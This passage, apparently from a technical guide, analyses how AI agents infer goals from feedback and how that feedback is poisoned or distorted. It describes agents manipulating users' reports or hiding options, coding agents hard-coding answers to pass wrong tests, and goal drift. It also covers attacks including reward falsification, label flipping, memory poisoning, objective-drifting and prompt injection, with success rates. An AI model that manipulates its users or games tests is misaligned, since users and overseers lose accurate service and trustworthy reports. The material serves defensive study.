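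This protection is weaker than the middling flight's. If the attacker also falsified the rewards for the first option, they could make the second weight look like −1. With a first weight of 0, the options would appear to be worth −1, −2 and −2, so the first would look best. The attacker would have to falsify the reward every time the learner chose the first option, so the attack would take a lot of falsification, but it would be possible. For the middling flight, no amount of falsification would be enough.

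Both kinds of resistance depend on the list of options and features. Wang and colleagues point out that removing the third option makes their example attackable. They also show that an ordinary bandit is always attackable, because its arms share no features, so the attacker can lower one arm's apparent reward without affecting another's. Adding features can also weaken resistance, because the agent can then represent more goals that an attacker could steer it toward. For example, the middling flight would lose its protection if the agent added a feature that only this flight had, such as the name of its airline.

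### How well the test predicts attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on four standard simulated tasks. Real tasks are rarely linear, so a neural network first learned an approximate linear description of each one. Because this learning is partly random, different runs on the same task produced some descriptions that the test classed as attackable and others as resistant. They collected 100 of each kind for every task and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

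| Task | What the attacker wanted | Attack succeeded, where the test predicted success | Attack failed, where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Never reach the goal square | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum out sideways | 97% | 93% |

The successful attacks are strong evidence that the test can find real weaknesses. The failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety, because the attack came from solving the same optimisation problem that had predicted it would fail, and a different attack might have worked. Even this attack left learners with the attacker's behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases that the test had classed as resistant. The same task could be classed as vulnerable or resistant depending on its linear description, so a verdict applies to that description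 and may not hold for the task itself.

The test is also sensitive to measurement errors when ε is close to zero. In a separate experiment on artificial environments, the researchers added random errors to the reward weights. At the highest error level, the test's result stayed correct in at least 98% of the clear cases but only 60% of those near the boundary. Even small errors in the features often reversed the result. A designer should therefore treat a value near zero as "unknown" and check the features especially carefully.

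### What carries over to inferred goals

These results concern learned policies, and the learners need not form any belief about what someone wants. The middling flight is just as resistant when an agent infers a goal. If no goal that the agent considers makes that flight the sole best option, no feedback can make the agent infer such a goal. Uncertainty does not help the attacker either, because an agent that averages over several goals still values the middling flight at the average of the other two flights.

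An attacker needs little false feedback to steer a bandit learner that keeps improving, but steering a booking agent may not be as easy. In the bandit, the true rewards for arm B did not expose the attack, because 0.5 still looked better than the false 0.1 for arm A. When a booking agent follows a false goal, the user can see the wrong booking and correct it. After two forged choices, the probability of F is 0.86 and the agent books a fast flight. If the user changes the booking to a cheap one, the odds of F fall by a factor of 7.39 and its probability drops to 0.45, so the agent goes back to cheap flights. The attacker then has to forge another choice for every correction made while the agent follows the false goal, whereas the bandit attacker had to falsify rewards only when the learner strayed from the target. Corrections no longer protect the user if the attacker can block them or the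 agent stops treating them as evidence.

Attacks on preference data are closer to goal inference. Developers often train a language model by fitting a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then training the model to score well on it. An attacker who reverses some of the comparisons changes the reward function itself. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the fewest reversals that produce a given change. Different sets of reversals can produce the same reward function, so an attacker can often replace an unnecessarily large set with a smaller one. The number of reversals in a known attack may therefore overstate how many an attacker needs.

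As with the refund agent, a false goal can spread to other tasks. If the booking agent also arranges hotels and trains, two forged flight choices could lead it to pay more for speed and convenience in all its bookings. A designer estimating the harm from an attack should therefore count the decisions that depend on the same inferred goal as well as the forgeries.

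## Judging whether the source of feedback has aims of its own

A source of feedback can have its own aims without being an attacker who forges choices. Suppose the booking agent serves an employer who wants cheap flights, but learns from a traveller who likes fast ones and doesn't pay for them. As with the airline's loyalty points, the feedback is real but reflects the goal of someone other than the principal. A traveller who knows that the agent is learning might also pick faster flights than they need, so that it books fast flights in future. The likelihoods therefore depend on what the source wants from the agent, and the designer has to decide how to model that before applying Bayes' rule.

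### When the source and the agent share a payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in the same environment and each sees what the other does. Only the person knows the reward function, and the agent starts with a prior over what it might be. Both receive the person's actual reward. An agent that learns that someone wants coffee therefore tries to get them coffee and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

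The person has a reason to teach the agent the goal, because both gain when the agent understands it. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The agent watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the person did the same with the agent watching, the agent would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50.

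A good teacher behaves differently from an expert working alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this from experienced users. They simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the goal more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. In one case, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas.

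A person and an agent who share a payoff may still misunderstand each other. The best pair of strategies assumes that they agreed on a code beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for a pair that has to learn by playing repeatedly. In these methods, the person rarely changes strategy and the agent adapts quickly. Over many rounds, they earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problems that most experts believe to be different, are the same. Poor results are therefore weak evidence that a source of feedback is working against the agent.

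If the agent and the person share a payoff, the agent can treat a surprising choice as a lesson, because the person would sacrifice reward only to improve the agent's beliefs. The agent can also trust the person's answers to its questions, because misleading it would hurt the person too. If the payoffs differ, a surprising choice may be an attempt to plant a false goal, and each question gives the source of the feedback another chance to plant one.

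### Several people with different wishes

Payoffs can differ even when all the users are legitimate. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), several people give demonstrations to an agent, which then tries to maximise their total reward, but each person cares only about their own.

For example, Ana and Ben share a booking agent. It uses their choices to estimate what an hour of travel time is worth to each of them, then acts on the average. An hour is worth $20 to Ana and $40 to Ben, so the average is $30 if both choose honestly. If Ben chooses flights as though an hour were worth $60, the average rises to $40, which is the value he wants the agent to use. Ana can respond by acting as though her time were worth less than $20.

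A later paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that a widely used family of IRL methods has this weakness. As in Ben's case, the best misleading demonstration is the result the demonstrator wants multiplied by the number of people, minus everyone else's demonstrations. A computer can find it quickly even in tasks with many steps, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect these methods.

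A designer might look for a better way to combine the demonstrations. In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome, which here is the agent's behaviour. A strategy is dominant if it serves a person at least as well as any other strategy, whatever other people do. If everyone has a dominant strategy, nobody gains by adjusting to what they expect others to do.

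Fickinger and colleagues prove that when people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the agent does later, very few mechanisms give them no incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Those that don't use chance either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Those that use chance can do little more than choose at random among similar rules.

The proof relies on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The theorem covers elections and any other process in which each person picks from a finite list of strategies, the combination of choices determines the outcome, and people may have any preferences about the outcomes. A demonstration is a choice from a finite list of possible courses of action. If it has almost no direct effect on the person who gives it, they care only about how it influences the agent, so it works like a vote. The IRL algorithm is then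 part of the rule for counting votes, however sophisticated it is.

As an example of the problem, suppose three colleagues need to take the same flight. The agent books whichever type of flight most of them choose in a trial, and breaks ties at random. One colleague values a middling flight at 0.55, a fast one at 0.40 and a cheap one at 0.05. Whether this colleague does best by choosing honestly depends on what the other two pick. If they pick a cheap flight and a fast one, the honest choice leads to a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while choosing the fast flight secures 0.40. If they pick a middling flight and a cheap one, the honest choice secures 0.55, while choosing the fast flight leads to the tie.

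Fickinger and colleagues also tested this kind of manipulation in a 5-by-6 grid. Their agent pooled one demonstration from each of two people and inferred a single reward function using maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes Boltzmann-rational choices between whole paths. It then followed the best path under that function. The second person valued the grid's three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person cared only about the first feature. But when the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to the second, the best demonstration the researchers found for the second person was misleading.

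The difference probably comes from how much the two people's interests overlap. In the honest case, the first person's demonstration already led the agent towards something the second valued highly. A test with like-minded users could therefore miss the problem. The experiment covers only two pairs of people in one small grid, but it shows that a person's honesty can depend on who else is teaching the agent.

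The comparisons that developers use to train language models raise the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. It also proves that any method that makes honesty a dominant strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers.

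Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by restricting the problem and using a median. Suppose Cleo, who values an hour at $25, joins Ana and Ben, and the agent uses the middle figure instead of the average. Ben can no longer gain by exaggerating, because $25 stays in the middle whether he acts as though his time were worth $40 or $400. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because it allows people to have any preferences, whereas here each person is simply less satisfied the further the agent's figure is from their own. The method applies a median to each feature of the reward function. It requires that every feature of the outcome can be adjusted independently, and it leaves a small incentive to lie that shrinks as each labeller provides more data.

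### Making a false demonstration costly

Fickinger et al. study a different remedy, which is to make people experience the outcomes of their own demonstrations. Suppose each of the three colleagues first has to take a trip on the type of flight they pick. The third colleague's honest choice is now worth 0.55 for that trip plus 0.33 for the shared one, or 0.88. Picking the fast flight is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so the honest choice is better for that colleague. With three voters and three options, Fickinger et al. calculate that this remedy reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9.

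The incentive to lie can disappear when the person's own choice matters enough to them compared with the agent's. Suppose each makes one choice, with rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M. If the person's own choice counts more than M times as much to them as the agent's, lying loses them more than M and gains them at most M, so honesty is a dominant strategy under any mechanism. In a grid experiment, the strategic person had reason to be honest once their own demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the agent's behaviour.

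That is a serious drawback, and it gets worse when people are nearly indifferent between options, because someone who values two flights at 0.50 and 0.49 loses almost nothing by demonstrating the wrong one. Longer trials also increase what a person loses by lying, but they delay when the agent starts serving the group.

Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. Suppose one person values three flights at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second flight has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure that draws out people's full rankings, although its worst-case result worsens as the number of options grows.

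Most importantly for security, consequences deter only the people who face them. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to get Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks on Twitter. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That is plausible when the accounts' owners write the messages, but if an attacker used a stolen password, the owner would face the consequences instead.

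### When the source wants to hide its goal

A source may also want the opposite of what the agent wants. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this as a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An attacker knows their own goal, but a defender has to infer it from the attacker's actions while responding to them.

The defender cannot simply apply Bayes' rule, because the likelihood of an action under each goal depends on the attacker's strategy, which the defender doesn't know and which may include feints. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by solving a related game in which the attacker chooses the goal as well as the actions. The solution gives the defender a strategy that depends only on what has happened so far and limits the average loss whatever the attacker does.

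In one example, a thief chooses between robbing a museum and a gallery on each of two nights, while a guard chooses which one to watch. A theft is worth 2/3 to this thief at the museum and 1/3 at the gallery, or half as much if the guard is there. A guard who has learned from records of earlier thieves, who preferred the gallery, waits there both nights, so the thief robs the museum twice and gets 4/3. A guard with no such records tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum and goes there on the second. The thief then gets an average of 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, for a total of 5/6.

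This thief does not try to mislead the guard. Going to the gallery first would earn only 1/4 on average, but it would draw the guard there on the second night and leave the museum free. This feint would earn 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12 in total, so it is worthwhile. The guard can respond by going where the thief went last with probability 7/8 instead of always. The direct plan and the feint then both earn 7/8, and no other plan earns more. The same limit holds if the thief prefers the gallery, with the two values swapped. The guard can secure this result without being sure which thief it faces.

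Zhang and colleagues also simulated break-ins on computer networks with ten possible attacker goals. Defenders who adapted during the attack lost less than those who relied on goals inferred from past attacks. The setup favoured adapting, because past and present attackers generally had different goals. The researchers suggest that an attacker cannot hide a goal indefinitely, since pursuing it eventually reveals it. This is less reassuring if the attacker needs to succeed only once, for example by obtaining a single large refund.

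Wrongly assuming cooperation can hurt an agent's performance. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which two cooperating agents try to keep an adversary away from a target while learning what the adversary wants. Two methods came close to the rewards of a standard baseline, but a method based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did not. Some systems plan their behaviour to defeat this kind of inference. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) develops three types of deception against observers who use IRL, to protect sensitive information such as the purpose of troop movements.

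But a zero-sum model can be too pessimistic. An airline and a traveller may disagree about the fare, but both want the trip to happen. An agent that treated everything the airline reported as hostile would ignore useful information about delays.

### When the agent influences its source

An agent can also influence the person giving it feedback. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent that serves someone with one of three possible preferences, which the person reports as a number. The agent can manipulate the person, expecting this to shift every report by one, and then undo the shift without losing information. It earns more than 2/3 on average by manipulating the person and correcting the report, compared with exactly 2/3 if it leaves the person alone and follows the report.

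An agent that learns from people's reports and is confident about how people react would therefore choose to distort those reports. If the person reacts differently from what the agent expects, its correction produces the wrong answer and the average reward falls to −2/3, below the 0 it would get by shutting down. Following an undistorted report earns 2/3 whether or not the agent's expectation is right. A booking agent could make the same mistake by rushing users through a confusing form and then correcting their answers for the errors it expects.

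Even an agent that understands a person and shares their goal may have reasons to restrict what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify several in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. If the person chooses only by immediate reward, the agent may hide information so that the choice reveals a preference. This reason disappears if the person can state their preferences directly. The agent may also hide information to simplify a decision, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when the decision is simpler.

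The booking agent has a similar incentive to hide options. On the earlier menu of one fast flight and four cheap ones, hiding three of the cheap flights raises a speed-seeking user's chance of picking the fast one from 65% to 88%. But if the user wants a cheap flight, it raises the chance of picking the fast one by mistake from 3% to 12%. Emmons and colleagues prove that people who know the agent's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world, which is a good reason to tell users what the agent filters out.

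### A checklist for each source

A designer can ask these questions separately for each source and each part of the goal. For example, a traveller's choice of seat may be good evidence of what the employer would accept, even when the traveller's choice of fare is not.

1. Did anyone choose this feedback? If it comes from a sensor or an automatic test that nobody can tamper with, treat it as a measurement.
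2. Does the source know or care that the agent is learning? If not, ordinary inverse planning fits, but it recovers the source's goal, which may differ from the principal's.
3. Would the source and the principal rank everything the agent might do in the same order? If so, use an assistance game and expect some choices to be lessons.
4. If they would disagree about some actions, how much could the source gain by misleading the agent, and what would it cost them? Expect exaggeration wherever the gain is larger.
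5. Does the source gain what the principal loses? If so, use a non-cooperative model and choose actions for the loss they can guarantee to avoid.
6. Can anyone else alter or select the feedback on its way to the agent? If so, repeat the questions for them, because a sincere user's choices may arrive through an airline's app.
7. Can the agent affect what the source sees or reports? If so, test its plan against several assumptions about how people react, and reject a plan that works under only one of them.

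## Measuring how misleading feedback moves language-model agents

Evaluators need to see how a language-model agent behaves when some of its feedback is false, but behaviour alone does not show which of its beliefs has changed. A forged note, a false help page or a run of planted tickets could each make the refund agent pay immediately, but only the planted tickets changed its goal.

### A test that separates goals from facts

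Four steps can tell these cases apart:

1. **Expose.** Run the agent on its usual task with the misleading feedback, and run another copy without it.
2. **Correct the facts.** Tell both copies the truth about the situation and about what each action does, but nothing about what the shop wants.
3. **Offer a choice that depends only on the goal.** Spell out the results of every option, so that no leftover false belief can affect the decision.
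4. **Compare.** Repeat this many times, and compare how often the exposed and unexposed copies pick the option the attacker would like.

The refund agent, for example, could choose between two new procedures. The quick one takes one action and pays the correct sum 70% of the time, while the thorough one takes two actions and always pays it. The quick procedure scores 0 under the careful goal and 9 under the fast goal, and the thorough one scores 8 under both.

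| Misleading feedback | What it changes | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged note saying that a colleague checked the sum | Beliefs about facts | Pays at once | Picks the thorough procedure |
| False help page about opening records | Beliefs about which actions work | Pays at once | Picks the thorough procedure |
| Planted tickets that praise quick payment | Beliefs about the goal | Pays at once | Picks the quick procedure |

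The correction should not reveal that the old tickets were forged. If it did, an agent that reasons well would drop its conclusion about the goal, and the test would miss the change. A tester can reveal the forgery afterwards and give the agent the same choice again, to see whether it keeps the false goal after learning that the evidence was forged.

The final choice should also look different from the earlier tickets, because otherwise an agent may just repeat what it did before. The test needs many runs because a language model can respond differently each time. If 5 of 100 unexposed agents and 15 of 100 exposed ones pick the quick procedure, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

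The unexposed runs matter because an agent can act against its own beliefs and goals even when nobody misleads it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model had to collect a key, pass a door and reach a goal square on a grid. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and used a simple form of IRL to estimate its values from its moves. They calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it reasoned. In three failures, the model correctly reported that its way was blocked but chose that direction anyway.

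These estimates are rough. After the model had reasoned, the inferred values predicted 45% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But the experiment does give good reason to rely on the model's choices more than on its explanations. By the time the model stated a move in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

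None of the experiments on misleading feedback described below completes all four steps. Studies of goal drift come closest.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time, and it can happen without an attacker. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated share portfolio. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock was good for one goal and bad for the other, so the agent's purchases indicated which goal it was following.

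The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no competing influences. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2. In one version, agents with either a profit goal or an emissions goal read news and emails that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

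In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to its main goal. Nobody tried to influence it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, half of which added outside pressure. But in the hardest version, it often failed to sell the profitable stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction.

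The agents may have been copying their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with a meaningless token repeated to the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's past messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

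An agent may repeat its earlier purchases without having concluded that its principal wants profit, so Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end. GPT-4o mini usually gave a goal that differed at least partly from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4o mini's goal had changed, although the model could also have inferred its stated goal from the purchases in its context.

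Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more explicit instructions and models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models did not drift over 30 steps under pressure. But many drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further, while only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most of the models did recover after taking over in a simulated emergency room, so inherited drift depends on the task as well as the model.

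Some of what Menon and colleagues call drift may be a failure to act on the right goal rather than a change of goal. In one version, several models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also did much better when its instructions made clear that the budget included existing holdings, so ambiguous instructions may have caused part of its earlier drift.

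Obedience to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in a simple conflict was a poor predictor of drift. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user message asked for lower emissions, the two GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B was one of the models most likely to inherit drift, so testing only direct conflicts would have overestimated its resistance.

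Both studies include runs without the misleading messages and choices that mostly depend on the goal, but neither corrects the agent's beliefs before the final choice. This matters because the messages contain claims about consequences. One email in the study by Menon and colleagues warns a fund with an emissions goal that it may lose its mandate unless returns improve. An agent that then buys profitable stocks may have abandoned its goal, or it may think it can't reduce emissions without keeping the mandate. Telling the agent that the mandate is safe and then observing its next purchase would help distinguish these explanations.

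### Gradual pressure from an attacker

In AgentLAB's objective-drifting attack, the attacker can adapt to what the agent does. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, and how often it still succeeded when the agent saw the user's request again in every round. They also tested memory poisoning with invented user preferences.

| Model | Objective drifting | Objective drifting, with the request repeated | Memory poisoning |
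|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

A model that resists one kind of pressure may be vulnerable to another. GPT-5.1 had the best record in the portfolio experiments, but objective drifting succeeded against it in almost three-quarters of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better against objective drifting than it had after inheriting a drifted portfolio. Gemini 3 Flash resisted objective drifting well but was the most vulnerable to memory poisoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

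Repeating the request more than halved the attack's success rate against GPT-5.1. In those cases, the attack had probably not permanently replaced the original goal. But each repetition also gave the agent new, honest evidence about the goal, so the comparison does not settle whether the attack had replaced it.

AgentLAB shows that an agent's behaviour changed, but not which of its beliefs changed. If a shopping agent told to favour cheaper products buys an expensive brand, it may have stopped prioritising price, or it may have believed a false claim that the brand costs less in the long run. The benchmark does not correct such claims and then offer the agent another choice, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

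### Coding agents with wrong tests

Misleading feedback can also come from honest mistakes, such as a software test that expects the wrong answer. In 2024, Pan et al. and McKee-Reid et al. studied in-context reward hacking, in which a model repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback and ends up exploiting flaws in that feedback. Reward hacking usually develops during training, but this form can happen without any change to the model's weights.

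*COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents would abandon correct programs when some tests were wrong. Each of the 184 programming problems had four public tests, two of which expected wrong answers. Separate hidden tests, all correct, determined whether a program worked. After each attempt, the agent saw one public test that its program had failed, and could revise the program up to eight times.

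A correct program fails only the tests that are wrong, so an agent that starts with a correct program gets only false feedback until it breaks the program. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
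| Qwen3 8B after COBALT training | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B after COBALT training that included wrong tests | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

The COBALT method trains a model to improve a program one revision at a time, using recorded attempts as starting points. With correct tests on the full set of 250 problems, the COBALT-trained Qwen model improved from 46.6% to 56.9% over eight revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept improving when the tests were correct. When some tests were wrong, revising in response to failed tests made these models' results worse.

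Chen and colleagues then examined revisions that made a program pass a wrong test. For most models, 40% to 70% of these revisions changed which problem the program solved, often because the model inferred that it had misunderstood the task. Other revisions added faulty general logic or wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. GPT-5 classified the revisions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

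A model that concludes the task is different from what it first seemed has come close to inferring a false goal. Other revisions are harder to interpret. In one case, the model added a special case to a program for recognising prime numbers so that it accepted 0, and wrote in a comment that the feedback required this. The model may still have known that 0 is not prime, and concluded only that the tester wanted it accepted.

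The study does not test whether these changes last once the wrong tests are gone. One clue is that GPT-5 often reversed a bad revision when it next saw a correct test, and its score rose and fell from turn to turn. Claude's errors more often built on one another. A fuller experiment would withdraw the wrong tests, state the problem again and ask for a new program. If that program still accepted 0, it would show that the agent's misreading of the task had persisted without the wrong tests.

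Training greatly increased or reduced how often the model followed wrong tests, depending on what it included. The original Qwen model followed them in 229 revisions, which rose to 855 after fine-tuning and COBALT training. When the training also included wrong tests, the number fell to 85, although 64 of those revisions still changed which problem the program solved. This model scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, with 37.4% after eight revisions compared with 38.0% for the version trained without wrong tests.

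Training with wrong tests protected a second model, R1-Distill 8B, less well. The model stayed above its starting score of 42.5% for four revisions but dropped to 40.3% by the eighth. Its training had covered only short sequences of attempts. The wrong tests in training were of the same kind as those in the evaluation, so the results do not show that either model would resist other kinds of false feedback.

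### Why early mistakes last

An agent that receives both false and honest feedback may be unable to recover from a bad start. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, studied agents that review outside material, such as a loan application or a product description, whose supplier wants a particular verdict. In each of 112 tasks, the agent made a plan, consulted tools and revised the plan over several rounds. The tools could provide evidence against the supplier's preferred verdict. All the agents used GPT-5.1, with four ways of producing feedback.

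The first round corrected 46% of the plans that the material had pushed in the wrong direction. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. At these rates, about 44 of every 100 misled plans remain uncorrected after three rounds.

Zang and colleagues blocked correction in one round at a time to test whether later rounds corrected fewer plans only because harder cases remained. Blocking the first round raised the final success rate of the misleading material by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second round and 3.8 for the third. If difficulty were the whole explanation, blocking the first round would have postponed its corrections to the second, and the success rate would have risen by only about 3 points.

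The experiments also varied when the material arrived, what the agent kept from earlier rounds and how much contrary evidence the tools returned. In the standard version, the material arrives before planning, and the agent keeps its full history and looks for evidence itself.

| Version | Final success of the misleading material |
|---|---|
| Standard | 43.5% |
| Material arrives after round one | 38.7% |
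| Material arrives after round two | 34.4% |
| Material arrives after round three | 29.9% |
| Agent keeps only the task and the latest round | 30.7% |
| Neutral text replaces earlier plans and comments that supported the false direction | 27.2% |
| Tools return no contrary evidence | 58.8% |

Giving the agent all the relevant contrary evidence reduced the misleading material's success rate below the standard 43.5%. The rate also depended on the first plan. When the researchers supplied that plan, the rate was 6.0% for a plan that leaned against the false direction, 17.3% for a neutral plan and 45.1% for one that leaned slightly towards the false direction.

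The order of the evidence makes no difference to a Bayesian learner if the evidence is exchangeable, meaning that under each goal a set of observations has the same probability in any order. The product of the likelihood ratios is then the same too. Suppose the booking agent starts with a probability of 0.10 for F (fast flights) and sees one forged choice of a fast flight and one honest choice of a cheap one. The probability of F ends at 0.10 whichever comes first. If later evidence counts for less, as in the belief-dynamics formula with α at 0.5, it ends at 0.26 when the forged choice comes first and 0.03 when the honest one does.

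The effect of arrival time does not prove that Zang and colleagues' agents depart from Bayes' rule. Every version had the same number of rounds after the misleading material arrived, so agents that saw it later had already collected more accurate evidence. The agents also chose what to look up, so early material could have changed which evidence they found.

The effect of retained history is stronger evidence. An agent's earlier plan adds no new information about a loan or a product, so replacing it with neutral text should not change a Bayesian learner's conclusion. But replacing it lowered the success rate from 43.5% to 27.2%. The agents may be counting the same material twice, once when they first read it and again when they read their own plans based on it. If the booking agent did this, a single forged choice would raise the probability of F to 0.86 instead of 0.45.

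The study shows that verdicts changed, but verdicts depend on facts as well as goals. A reviewer who recommends a risky product may have false beliefs about the risk, or may have stopped giving it enough weight. Returning all the contrary evidence is similar to correcting the facts, but to tell whether the reviewer's goal had changed, researchers would need to have it choose between products whose risks are fully stated.

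### Misjudging who is speaking

An agent cannot weigh feedback by its source if it gets the source wrong. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that language models identify the source of text largely from its wording, even when a label gives the true source. They used the models' internal activations to estimate how strongly the models treated text as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% in the group where this estimate was lowest for the planted text and 70% in the group where it was highest.

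An agent inferring its user's goal may interpret a stranger's text as if the user had written it, even if it has an accurate model of how each source gives feedback. To test for this, a tester can give the agent the same feedback with different source labels, then offer a choice that depends only on the goal. If the feedback changes the agent's choices just as much when the label names an unknown website as when it names the user, the label isn't affecting how the agent weighs the feedback.

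## Choosing the prior over goals

An agent can follow false feedback even when it has honest evidence or a correct label for the source. The designer can set a prior before any feedback arrives, so the prior gives some protection even if the agent never notices that the feedback is false. The designer can strengthen the prior, weight it towards simpler goals, centre it on the principal's instructions, or use it to rule some goals out.

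### Making the prior stronger

In the booking example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 against goal F (fast flights), and each choice of a fast flight multiplies the odds of F by 7.39. The table shows what happens if the designer raises the prior odds.

| Prior odds against F | False choices that make F the likelier goal | Choices needed from a user who does want fast flights, on average | Chance that a cheap-flight user's own slips ever make F likelier |
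|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| 99 to 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.25% |
| 9,999 to 1 | 5 | 6.6 | 0.005% |

If the prior is about 1,000 times stronger, an attacker needs only three more false choices, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the odds. An honest user with an unusual goal needs slightly more additional choices than the attacker, since that user picks the wrong flight 12% of the time and an attacker never does. Until the agent infers this user's goal, it keeps booking flights that the user doesn't want.

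If one user in ten wants fast flights, prior odds of 9 to 1 in favor of cheap flights give the best bookings on average when nobody is attacking. Odds of 9,999 to 1 would require about 3.9 extra choices, on average, from each user who wants fast flights. The stronger prior may be worthwhile if an attacker has only a few chances to forge feedback, or if nearly all users share a goal. But a strong prior is a poor substitute for honest feedback. As calculated earlier, if an honest user wants cheap flights but slips 12% of the time, twenty of their choices raise the number of forgeries an attacker needs from 2 to about 17. To get the same protection from the prior alone, the designer would have to multiply the odds by more than ten trillion, and a user who wanted fast flights would then need about 22 choices to show the agent that goal.

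### Favouring simpler goals

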